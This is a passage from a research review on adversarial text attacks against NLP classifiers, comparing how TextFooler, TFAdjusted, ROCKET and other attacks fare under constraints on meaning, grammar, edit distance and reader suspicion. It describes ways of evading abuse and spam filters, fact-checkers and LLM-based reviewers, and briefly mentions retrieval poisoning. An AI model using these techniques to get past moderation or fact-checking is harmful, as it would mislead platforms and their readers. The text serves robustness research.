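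Individual ratings are also unreliable. Of the 315 texts that received three ratings, only 43 got the same score from all three raters. Nearly every text in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey got only one yes-or-no judgement, so their results are useful for comparing attacks but not for determining which texts would pass a given ε_ns.

Raters' expectations also affect how suspicious a text looks. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues correctly told raters that a computer had altered most of the texts. The average score rose from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals and from 2.42 to 2.64 for perturbed texts, so forewarned raters found originals as suspicious as other raters had found perturbed texts. The order of the attacks stayed the same, which suggests that comparisons between attacks are more reliable than any fixed threshold.

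### Programs in place of judges

Morris and colleagues suggest training a model to classify texts as real or perturbed, as the judges do. Such a detector needs few resources to run, but it predicts whether a computer altered a text, not whether a reader would suspect it. It might pick up statistical patterns that no reader would notice, or accept a phrase that many readers would find odd.

Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score texts on their five-point scale and concluded that it was better at detecting alterations than at predicting human suspicion. It still made clear mistakes in detection. It gave an unaltered review 4 out of 5 because of the phrase "yawning with admiration", and gave 1 to a TextFooler result that described "melodious music".

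Tonni and colleagues compared human suspicion with eleven measures of similarity between the original and perturbed texts, including BLEU and BERTScore. The correlations ranged from −0.138 to 0.023, so a stricter limit on any of these scores would do little to reduce suspicion.

They then trained models to predict the human ratings directly. The best one combined BERT with a second model that used 322 numerical features, including the share of words changed, grammar-checker results and GPT-4's score. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the human ratings and accounted for about 27% of the variation. Because the raters disagreed so often, even a very good model would fall well short of a perfect correlation.

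The predicted suspicion score was still accurate enough to be useful as a constraint. Tonni and colleagues added a rule to TextFooler that rejected any candidate with a predicted score above 2.5. For 23 reviews, they showed five raters the results with and without the rule and asked which looked more like human writing. The majority chose the version with the rule in 18 cases. The average suspicion score fell from 2.61 to 2.26 on the five-point scale.

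The 23 reviews were selected from cases where TextFooler's usual output had a high predicted score and the new rule lowered it, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rule would help in general. An attack can also exploit the predictor's mistakes, as it can a sentence encoder's. In one case, the rule led TextFooler to write "make chan's action sequences tedium" where the original had "boring". The predictor rated this as less suspicious than the original, but the raters narrowly preferred the version without the rule, which had "uninspiring".

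### Longer texts and rewrites by language models

All these results concern short texts with individual words or characters changed. A few altered words may be much harder to find in a long document. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) describes attacks on scientific papers that aim to mislead language models acting as peer reviewers. Readers with experience of academic writing had difficulty detecting synonym substitutions even when they knew the paper had been attacked. Another attack scattered small disturbances through the paper, and readers often felt that something was wrong but couldn't identify the paragraph.

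A language model that rewrites a whole sentence can avoid the awkward substitutes that make many synonym attacks noticeable. Tonni and colleagues expect such rewrites to be harder to notice but leave the question to future research. They also cite a 2022 study by Lei and colleagues in which people rated the output of a phrase-level attack as less grammatical than human writing.

Recent studies provide only indirect evidence on whether rewrites look unmodified. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had people and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrite true and false personal stories to fool a lie-detection model. The instructions required them to keep the meaning and make the text grammatical and natural. Another 349 people then judged whether each version followed realistically from a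 three-sentence summary of the story. The language model's rewrites did as well as the originals, while the human rewrites did worse. But this mainly tests meaning, since a reader can find a story consistent with its summary and still suspect that a computer altered it.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) measures suspicion more directly, though for documents planted in the collection that a language-model system searches before it answers. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents, 150 harmless and 150 from each of three attacks. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4 out of 5. The paper cautions that this design can detect large differences but can't prove that planted documents are indistinguishable from harmless ones. For example, if two groups of 150 documents had flag rates near 20%, the difference between those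 rates would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

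## Two published attacks tested against the constraints

The papers that introduced TextFooler and GeneticAttack claimed that their perturbed texts keep the original meaning, stay grammatical and look natural. Morris and colleagues saw many perturbed texts that seemed to break these constraints, so they measured how often this happened. They then tightened the constraints and measured how often the attack still worked.

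### How the tests worked

TextFooler attacked BERT on long film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and single sentences from the Movie Review dataset (MR). GeneticAttack attacked an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on IMDB reviews. Each classifier labelled texts as positive or negative, and each dataset supplied 1,000 texts.

Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 100 successful results drawn at random for each combination of attack and dataset. Workers had to have completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate above 99%, and they earned five or six cents per answer. The grammar test needed no human judges, so it covered all 3,115 successful results.

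Crowd workers can misunderstand questions about meaning. When Hauser and colleagues piloted a similar survey, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added an explanatory note and used test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to catch careless answers. Morris and colleagues used no such pairs but recommended them for future surveys. Misunderstandings of this kind would raise the ratings, so they can't explain low ones.

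### Ratings of meaning

TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 out of 5 for preserving meaning, and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. Both are well below 4 ("Agree"), the level Morris and colleagues require. They suspect TextFooler scored higher because it checks sentence similarity, but the two attacks also targeted different models and used different search methods.

The averages imply a minimum failure rate. No text can score below 1, so with an average of 3.28, at most 76% of TextFooler's texts can have reached 4 (0.76 × 4 + 0.24 × 1 = 3.28), and at least 24% failed. The same calculation gives at least 43% for GeneticAttack. The true rates are probably much higher, because these minimums assume that all ten judges gave every failing text the lowest possible rating.

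Jin and colleagues had reported far better results for TextFooler. Their two judges rated each pair of texts as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average for MR was 0.91. Morris and colleagues' rating for MR was 3.37 on a scale of 1 to 5, which converts to 0.59 on a scale of 0 to 1. The wording of the question may explain part of the gap, but the studies also used different judges, and Jin and colleagues' texts had fooled an LSTM instead of BERT.

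Jin and colleagues also found that people's labels for the original and perturbed MR sentences agreed 92% of the time. This is compatible with the low ratings for meaning, since a review can lose some of its meaning and still express the same sentiment.

### Grammatical errors

LanguageTool found more errors in the perturbed text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's results and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some of these errors are rare in human writing. A wrong verb form after words like "can't", as in "i can't compares friday after next to them", occurred 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the perturbed texts. Errors such as "want to knew" rose from 2 to 123.

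TextFooler added errors to 52.8% of IMDB reviews and 61.2% of Yelp reviews, but to only 28.3% of MR sentences, which are shorter. By Jin and colleagues' figures, it changes about 13 words in an average IMDB review and about 3 in an average MR sentence, so a long review has more chances to pick up an error. The higher rates for reviews therefore don't mean that TextFooler's substitutes fit long texts less well.

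Morris and colleagues give two more grammar figures that are easy to confuse. They write in the abstract that 38% of perturbations introduce grammatical errors, and in the introduction that LanguageTool detected 39% more errors in the perturbed texts than in the originals. The first figure is a share of texts, while the second is a rise in the total number of errors, as from 100 to 139, and a few very bad texts could account for most of that rise.

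The 38% also differs from the 50% and 32% above. It is probably TextFooler's average over five datasets, which is 37.8%. Two of these, SNLI and MNLI, consist of short sentence pairs for textual entailment, and TextFooler added errors to only 26.7% of the SNLI examples and 20.1% of the MNLI examples.

### Real or altered

Judges guessed whether MR sentences were real or computer-altered. Morris and colleagues limited this test to MR because longer texts would have taken judges too much time. With ten judges for each of 100 originals and 100 perturbed texts, there were 2,000 guesses:

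| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 814 | 186 |
| Perturbed by TextFooler | 430 | 570 |

Judges guessed correctly 1,384 times (814 on originals and 570 on perturbed texts), or 69.2% of the total. They flagged 57.0% of the perturbed texts and 18.6% of the originals, close to the rates in the later survey of 378 readers. They were right 75.4% of the time when they flagged a text (570 of 756) and 65.4% of the time when they called it real (814 of 1,244).

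### TFAdjusted, a stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches as TextFooler does but applies stricter constraints at every step. Each substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the word it replaces. The perturbed text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and LanguageTool must find no added errors.

Both similarity thresholds come from human ratings (see the section on semantics). The 0.98 threshold applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder and TextFooler's applies to USE, so the two aren't directly comparable.

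| Dataset | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Judges also found the new MR texts harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time instead of 69.2%. Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is fairly robust to these attacks when the perturbations have to preserve meaning and grammar.

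They also list ten randomly chosen attempts on MR sentences. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Some of the successes that TFAdjusted lost were poor adversarial examples. TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", so the new labels may well have been correct. But TFAdjusted also failed on a sentence where TextFooler had only changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", a change many readers would probably accept.

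The one remaining successful attack changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits". This is better than TextFooler's "some clever smithereens", though "traits" is still an odd word for moments in a film.

### Which constraint made the difference

To find out which constraint lowered the success rate most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time:

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
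|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

(The paper gives TFAdjusted's success rate on MNLI as 14.3% here and 14.8% in its main results.)

The word-similarity constraint mattered most. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on IMDB to 87.1%, slightly above TextFooler's own 85.0%, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. A high sentence threshold alone therefore did little to limit the attack's success on IMDB.

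Removing the grammar check raised attack success by less than two points on every dataset. This measures only what the check adds to the other two constraints. The increase may be small because few of the remaining substitutes break the grammar, or because LanguageTool misses most of those that do.

### Training on the perturbed texts

In adversarial training, developers add adversarial examples to a model's training data with the labels of the original texts. If a perturbation has changed the correct label, the model trains on a mislabeled example, such as "just memorable" labeled negative.

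Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 MR training sentences with TextFooler, which produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and with TFAdjusted, which produced 825. They added each set to the original data, trained BERT for ten rounds, and averaged the results over five random starting points. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, though not by much, and TFAdjusted's raised it slightly.

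The result fits the idea that better examples make better training data, but one set is also nine times the size of the other. A fair test would compare 825 examples from each attack.

Neither set made BERT significantly more robust when Morris and colleagues repeated the attacks on 1,000 test sentences. Jin and colleagues had reported that accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model of each kind and had a lucky result.

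When Hauser and colleagues later added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2% on news stories but rose from 90.5% to 95.1% on Yelp reviews.

### Separating the search from the constraints

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, at 99.7% versus 97.0% against an LSTM on IMDB and 95.8% versus 70.0% against the InferSent model on SNLI. The difference could come from a better search method or looser constraints, because the two attacks differ in both.

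Morris and colleagues separated the two by running both search methods against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences under the same constraints:

| Constraints | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

GeneticAttack's search did slightly better than TextFooler's under both sets of constraints, so the search can't explain TextFooler's reported lead, which leaves the constraints as the explanation. Switching constraints changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while switching searches changed it by less than 4.

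This evidence is good but indirect. Jin and colleagues' comparison used other datasets and models, and Morris and colleagues didn't run the two searches under GeneticAttack's original constraints. The gap between 10.6% and 12.0% amounts to at most 14 sentences, so it could be chance. The broader conclusion doesn't depend on that gap, because a tie between the searches would also rule out TextFooler's search as the source of its lead.

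GeneticAttack's search uses many more queries. Under TextFooler's constraints, it averaged 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler's search. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, it averaged 4,432, compared with 27. An attacker who pays for each query might reasonably prefer TextFooler's slightly weaker search.

The 91.1% in this comparison doesn't match the 86.6% that Morris and colleagues give elsewhere for TextFooler on MR. The lower figure follows from the accuracies Jin and colleagues published, which fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, a loss of 86.6% of the correct answers. The IMDB and Yelp figures also match Jin and colleagues' accuracies. Morris and colleagues probably took those three rates from the earlier paper and got 91.1% from a new run.

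### Weak points in the study

TFAdjusted's perfect score for grammar was guaranteed, because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and graded them.

The ratings for meaning come from people, so they are better evidence, but the average doesn't show what share of TFAdjusted's successes met the requirement. An average of 4.06 is possible if every text passed, or if up to about 94% of texts scored just under 4 and the rest scored 5, though neither extreme is likely. On Yelp, even the average missed the requirement, at 3.94.

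The texts compared before and after the change also differ. TFAdjusted succeeded on only about one in ten MR sentences, and these may be sentences where a very close substitute was enough. It changed 11.1% of the words on average, compared with 18.9% for TextFooler. Judges may have found its texts less suspicious partly because there were fewer changes to notice.

The thresholds are also open to Hauser and colleagues' objection that they discard lower-scoring swaps that people accept. The success rate therefore falls because the stricter attack loses some good examples as well as bad ones.

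The second effect could be large. If people would accept a quarter of TextFooler's successes on MR, those would be about 22% of all attempts, about twice TFAdjusted's success rate of 10.6%. So TFAdjusted's rate shows how often this search succeeds under these particular thresholds. An attack with a more accurate test for acceptable substitutes might succeed more often.

Hauser and colleagues tried several milder settings against BERT. They also corrected TextFooler's sentence check so that it always compares the new text with the original, not with the previous version.

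| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity (USE) | Compared with | Success on news stories | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The correction cut the success rate by 60 points on news stories and 41 points on Yelp, without any change to the thresholds. At thresholds of 0.8 and 0.90, the rates were already similar to TFAdjusted's. The success rate therefore falls steeply even at settings that Hauser and colleagues consider fairly mild, which supports Morris and colleagues' main finding despite the objection. But nobody rated the texts produced at these settings, so the results don't show which setting best separates good examples from bad ones.

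### What recent papers enforce and report

TextAttack's developers repeat the lesson in *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, part of their documentation. They ask researchers to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of quality and to derive thresholds from human evaluation. But the software also makes it easy to run the older attacks with their original settings.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences, uses the TextFooler and TextBugger attacks at TextAttack's default settings, partly because the library includes only attacks developed before 2021. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 91.54% to 6.59%. That is a success rate of about 93%, as high as the rates Morris and colleagues questioned in 2020.

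*RTD-Guard* (2026) still uses TFAdjusted, along with TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, to test a method for detecting attacks. The paper describes TFAdjusted as TextFooler with extra constraints on fluency and grammar, although the similarity thresholds had a much larger effect. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) states its constraints by category, including semantic and grammatical similarity, and applies them through TextAttack.

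Many papers on new attacks report quality measurements, but measuring a property after an attack is different from requiring it during the attack. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) lists four metrics: accuracy after the attack, number of queries, sentence similarity and share of words changed. It treats a low share of changed words as a sign of a less conspicuous edit. *PivotAttack* (2026) adds a grammatical error rate from LanguageTool. It claims the best results on every measure, but the rival attack TextHacker had a slightly lower error rate (0.27 against 0.31).

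*LBA* (2026) goes further and reports similarity, share of words changed, added grammatical errors and perplexity. It excludes attacks with much lower success rates from the quality comparison, which partly addresses the problem that a weak attack may succeed only on easy texts. It also uses GPT-4o as a judge, and its metrics include the share of perturbed texts that GPT-4o labelled correctly.

The confusion between search and constraints also persists. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic algorithm with no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning, and compares it with two earlier attacks that have such constraints, BAE and A2T. On MR, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51%, while BAE reduced it to 36.49% and A2T to 59.76%.

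GAversary also changed 20.7% of the words, while BAE changed 13.7% and A2T 12.0%. In one example, "tears cascade over the screen" became "crying cascade over per screen". Singh and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and recommend the attack where fidelity to the text matters less. Without a run under equal constraints, it is unclear how much of GAversary's lead comes from its search.

Attacks that rewrite whole sentences often use a language model to check the meaning. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) counts a rewrite as successful only if its similarity score passes a threshold, its core assertion is unchanged, the text is coherent and the classifier mislabels it. This is close to the form that Morris and colleagues proposed, with coherence covering grammar, readability and natural flow.

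Sultana and colleagues used a language model's similarity score as the constraint, with a minimum of 7 when GPT-4o was the judge and 6 when Llama-3-70B was. They chose 6 because Llama gave dissimilar pairs 1 or 2 and similar pairs 6 or more, so that threshold came from a gap in the judge's scores and not from human ratings.

The researchers read the results themselves and found that attacks on hate-speech and toxic-comment filters often made the text less aggressive. If a rewritten comment is no longer hateful, a classifier that lets it through has made no mistake. They also found that attacks on spam filters often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders.

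Some papers still lack the human check. *destroR* (2025), for example, describes attacks on Bangla text as meaning-preserving but acknowledges that only a program has checked the meaning. It also warns that its sentence encoder can overestimate similarity for very short texts.

The following success rates come from these papers and from *AtomEval* (2026), which studies attacks on models that check claims against evidence. In the papers by Wang and Lin and by Singh and colleagues, the rate is the accuracy lost divided by the original accuracy.

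| Source | Model and task | Constraints or limits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin | BERT, film-review sentences | TextFooler's defaults | 93% |
| Singh and colleagues | BERT, film-review sentences | None on part of speech or similarity | 77% |
| *PivotAttack* | BERT, Yelp reviews | 100 queries; 1% of words changed on average | 9.7% |
| Sultana and colleagues | GPT-4o, hate speech | GPT-4o similarity score of at least 7 | 96.8% |
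| Sultana and colleagues | GPT-4o, spam text messages | GPT-4o similarity score of at least 7 | 51.5% |
| *AtomEval* | BERT, fact-checking | None beyond fooling the model | 90.03% |
| *AtomEval* | BERT, fact-checking | The claim must pass a validity check | 15.11% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks or the models, because nearly everything differs between the rows. PivotAttack's low rate, for example, comes from a test in which the attacker could make only 100 queries and saw only the predicted label.

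The two *AtomEval* rows are the exception, because they describe the same attack on the same model. Mistral-7B, a language model, rewrote claims to fool the fact-checker. *AtomEval* counts a rewrite as valid only if it still makes the same factual assertion, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the label. Many rewrites failed because they weakened, dropped or narrowed part of the claim. A filter for surface quality caught few of these, leaving a success rate of 89.43%.

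The validity check also changed which attacker looked stronger. When GPT-4.1 wrote the claims for the same kind of attack, 51.66% of its attempts both fooled the fact-checker and passed the check, more than three times Mistral-7B's rate.

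## Which constraints different uses need

When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. The choice of constraints can therefore decide whether a model looks fragile or robust. Morris and colleagues don't claim that their strict settings suit every purpose. Some attackers need fewer constraints, and many people who generate adversarial examples aren't attackers.

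### Five options for an attacker

The four types of constraint build on an earlier list. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked researchers to state a realistic threat model, which says what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. They described five options for what an attacker may submit:

| Option | Who chooses the starting point | Limit on the input | Example |
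|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Not the attacker | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Not the attacker | It keeps the original's content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | It looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
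| Unconstrained input | The attacker | None | Anything that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view match and alters the video to get past an automatic copyright check. Viewers can see the cropping or added border, but they tolerate it because they want to watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues describe these viewers as colluding with the attacker.

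In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018), Gilmer et al. looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an indistinguishable change, and found no convincing case. A subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't hide a change can often succeed with a visible one, which makes subtlety a preference rather than a constraint. For example, many papers on small perturbations mention altered stop signs that fool self-driving cars, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

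A defence built for the wrong constraint can fail completely. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence at the time for models that classify handwritten digits, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed only the background pixels, by any amount, which left the digits easy to read but reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. They also drew random lines across the images and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

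### Where the two lists differ

Non-suspicion appears on both lists, and Morris and colleagues' semantics constraint is close to content preservation. The rest don't line up so well.

An attacker in a given situation has one of Gilmer and colleagues' options, but can combine several of Morris and colleagues' constraints. Morris and colleagues' definition assumes an original input x, which three of the five options don't need. If a spammer writes a message from scratch, there is no original to measure an edit distance from.

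This is also why the two lists treat non-suspicion slightly differently. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether an input looks real, while Morris and colleagues ask whether it looks unmodified. A newly written message can look fake even though nobody has modified it.

None of the five options corresponds to grammaticality or edit distance. Gilmer and colleagues devised them without specifically discussing attacks on text. Morris and colleagues leave indistinguishability out of their four types because they hold that readers can always tell two different texts apart. In his paper on second-order examples, Morris instead splits the idea into two goals. Some text attacks aim for "visual" imperceptibility, with few visible changes, which leads to an edit distance constraint, and others aim for "semantic" imperceptibility, with no change of meaning, which leads to a semantics constraint.

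### Four questions that determine the constraints

Gilmer and colleagues' examples differ in where the input comes from, what it must contain and how people react to it. For text, these differences lead to four questions:

1. **Does the attacker start from a given text?** If so, the perturbed input can be compared with the original. If not, constraints can only apply to the finished text. An attacker who is free to choose may not need a perturbation at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", which submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong.
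2. **What must survive the change?** It may be the full meaning, a single claim, an insult or a link. The less that has to survive, the weaker the semantics constraint.
3. **Who reads the result?** The reader may be an ally of the attacker, a victim, a neutral third party or nobody.
4. **Does that reader object to alteration?** More exactly, would the attack fail if the reader noticed it? Only then is non-suspicion a requirement.

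A limit on edit distance is useful mainly as a proxy for another property, such as readability. None of these questions leads directly to such a limit, and attackers seldom care how many characters they change as long as the text still serves their purpose.

### Five cases

**A plagiarised paper.** Morris and colleagues illustrate grammaticality with a student trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker, but this use needs other constraints too. The paper must also look unaltered by the standards of academic writing, or the lecturer would object. Its meaning can shift somewhat, as long as it still answers the assignment. A maximum edit distance would hinder the student, because the checker looks for shared wording. But "copied" must still be the correct label, because a student who rewrites the source so thoroughly that it becomes original work hasn't fooled the checker.

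**An illegally shared PDF.** Morris and colleagues adapt this case from the boxing match. Readers want a particular book, so the altered text must keep the book's meaning throughout. They know someone has altered the file to avoid detection, and they don't mind. They will tolerate a few grammatical errors, but a novel with an error in every sentence would be tiresome.

**Someone who disguises the spelling of an abusive post** wants the insult to get past a filter and reach its target. The target may notice the odd spelling, but the insult is just as clear, so the post doesn't need to be grammatical or avoid suspicion. The misspelled words must stay readable, and a limit on edits can help to ensure this. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, try to preserve the meaning of hateful posts and measure the edit distance, though the posts they use date from 2014 and 2015.

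A spammer usually needs to deliver an advertisement or a link, not a particular text. Gilmer and colleagues note that spammers misspell typical spam words and put messages into images they create from scratch. Natural writing helps because more people will reply to it, but clumsy spam can still earn money. A yes-or-no constraint doesn't capture this well, because each awkward phrase may lose the spammer a few replies without making the attack fail.

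**False news meant to be believed** must keep its claim when reworded and readers must trust it, so awkward wording can defeat the purpose. The constraints on the rewriting attack in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* suit this use. The attack must preserve the core assertion and produce coherent text, but it has no limit on edit distance.

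That attack also works under realistic conditions, with ten queries per claim and no access to the fact-checker's confidence scores. It succeeded about 20% to 40% of the time against fact-checking systems built on large language models, while older attacks that change single words or characters succeeded at most 3.9% of the time. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the older attacks need confidence scores and had to be developed on substitute models. Still, an edit distance limit would have excluded many of the rewrites that a propagandist could use.

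The following table summarises the constraints for each case. "Helps" means that the property makes the attack more useful but isn't essential.

| Case | Semantics | Grammaticality | Edit distance limit | Non-suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plagiarised paper | Partly: it must still answer the assignment | Required | Harmful to the attacker | Required |
| Illegally shared PDF | Required throughout | Helps | Not needed | Not needed |
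| Abusive post | The insult must stay clear | Not needed | Helps readability | Not needed |
| Spam | Only the payload must survive | Helps | Often undefined | Helps |
| False news | The claim must stay the same | Required in most settings | Not needed | Required |

### The case against requiring imperceptibility

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that researchers have mixed up four roles of adversarial examples. The examples can reveal security problems, measure robustness to varied inputs, help explain a model's decisions, or serve as extra training data. Many papers claim to study security but test their attacks on film reviews, which few attackers have a reason to alter.

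For security research, Chen and colleagues prioritize fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning, and using few queries and little computing power. They consider small edits and good writing secondary. They concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, but they expect attackers to give up the secondary goals when these conflict with the main ones.

To test this, they built an attack called ROCKET from simple rules. It misspells words, inserts spaces and symbols, or adds irrelevant words before or after the text. They compared it with published attacks on ten datasets of unreliable news, fake reviews, abusive posts, spam and sensitive emails. Every attack targeted BERT and had access only to its decisions, not its confidence scores.

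The table below gives the results for abusive text. The first three columns of figures come from a dataset of tweets. The last column is a human rating of how well the abusive meaning survived, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (fully), averaged over that dataset and a second one.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Characters edited | Meaning preserved (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 10.8 | 0.87 |
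| PWWS | 9.9% | 107.2 | 18.1 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139.1 | 22.1 | 0.35 |
| PSO | 66.9% | 233.1 | 13.4 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug, power 5 | 56.4% | 21.4 | 9.1 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, power 25 | 85.4% | 21.7 | 19.0 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1,083.4 | 1.98 |

ROCKET preserved the abusive meaning almost perfectly but made by far the largest changes. For this task, it added the word "peace" 180 times to tweets that averaged about 14 words. With a space before each copy, the additions total 1,080 characters, nearly all of the edit distance. A limit on edits would have excluded the attack that best preserved the meaning.

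The perplexity of the tweets fell by 98%, which would normally suggest much more fluent writing. Chen and colleagues suspect that the language model was trained on a lot of informal text. The repetition is a simpler explanation, because after a few copies of "peace", the next one is very easy to predict.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how much having to keep changes imperceptible hinders an attacker. ROCKET differs from the other attacks in both its search and its constraints, so its higher success rate could come from either. TextFooler is also at a disadvantage without confidence scores, which it normally uses to rank words.

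The two DeepWordBug rows give a cleaner comparison. At the higher power setting, the attack edited about twice as many characters and its success rate rose by 29 points, but its rating for preserved meaning fell from 1.45 to 1.03. So small changes helped keep the abuse readable, though ROCKET shows they aren't the only way to do so.

ROCKET had the highest success rate on four of the ten datasets and BERT-Attack on five, though BERT-Attack often destroyed the meaning of the text. No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of spam emails. A platform could also reject a post that repeats one word 180 times, but Chen and colleagues didn't test such a filter. The only defence they tested detects word substitutions, so an attack based on misspellings and added words would probably evade it.

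Their argument holds whether or not ROCKET is hard to stop. They collected examples from Chinese social media of people using misspellings and irrelevant words to get past filters, and many of these would not count as successful attacks if the definition required imperceptibility. The Alignment Forum post *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* makes a related complaint that many papers study imperceptible perturbations without explaining why.

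### Measuring robustness and explaining a model

Someone who measures robustness wants to know how often a model will make mistakes on the inputs it is likely to receive. The correct label must be known, but there is no reader to deceive, so non-suspicion is unnecessary. Requiring grammatical inputs can even make the result misleading if the system's users include people learning English.

In Gilmer and colleagues' paper, Goodfellow argues that tests should resemble the conditions in which a model will be used, including how often attackers are present. His example is an image model trained to resist attacks, which was less accurate than an ordinary model on unaltered pictures. It was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs.

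Small changes also help explain a model's decision. If replacing "film" with "films" in a movie review changes the predicted label, the decision depended on that one letter. If an attack rewrites the whole review, many differences could be responsible. An edit distance limit therefore makes sense for this purpose, even if the new sentence is ungrammatical or looks odd.

Edit distance also suits proofs of robustness, which must cover an exactly defined set of texts. But attackers don't have to stay within the limit, and ROCKET's 180 extra words would be far outside any of the certified radii reported earlier.

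### Building a benchmark

A benchmark needs correct labels above all. If a perturbation changes the correct answer without anyone noticing, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) therefore had people check the examples in *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), an adversarial version of a standard set of language tests.

Adversarial GLUE used 14 attack methods on five tasks, including sentiment classification and textual entailment. It kept automatically generated examples only if they fooled three different models. It also rejected word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed and chose the sentence-level examples that scored highest for similarity to the originals. Five annotators then judged the correct labels, and an example was acceptable if at least four of them chose the original label.

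Only about 10% of the generated examples met this standard. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rest either changed the original meaning or misled the annotators.

The rejected examples didn't all have the wrong label, since three votes out of five for the original label weren't enough. Some unaltered texts would fail the same test. In the survey of 378 readers by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the expected label to about 89% of original reviews. If five annotators were each right 89% of the time and judged independently, the chance of at least four correct labels would be

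5 × 0.89⁴ × 0.11 + 0.89⁵ ≈ 0.90.

So the rule would reject about 10% of unaltered reviews, compared with the 90% of adversarial examples it rejected. Entailment is harder to judge than sentiment, so the rejection rate for unaltered text could be higher in some tasks, but it is unlikely to account for most of the rejections.

The requirement to fool three models may also favour bad examples. When a perturbation changes the correct label, three good models are all likely to change their answers, and the filter counts this as three successful attacks. This is another reason to have people check the labels after the automatic filters.

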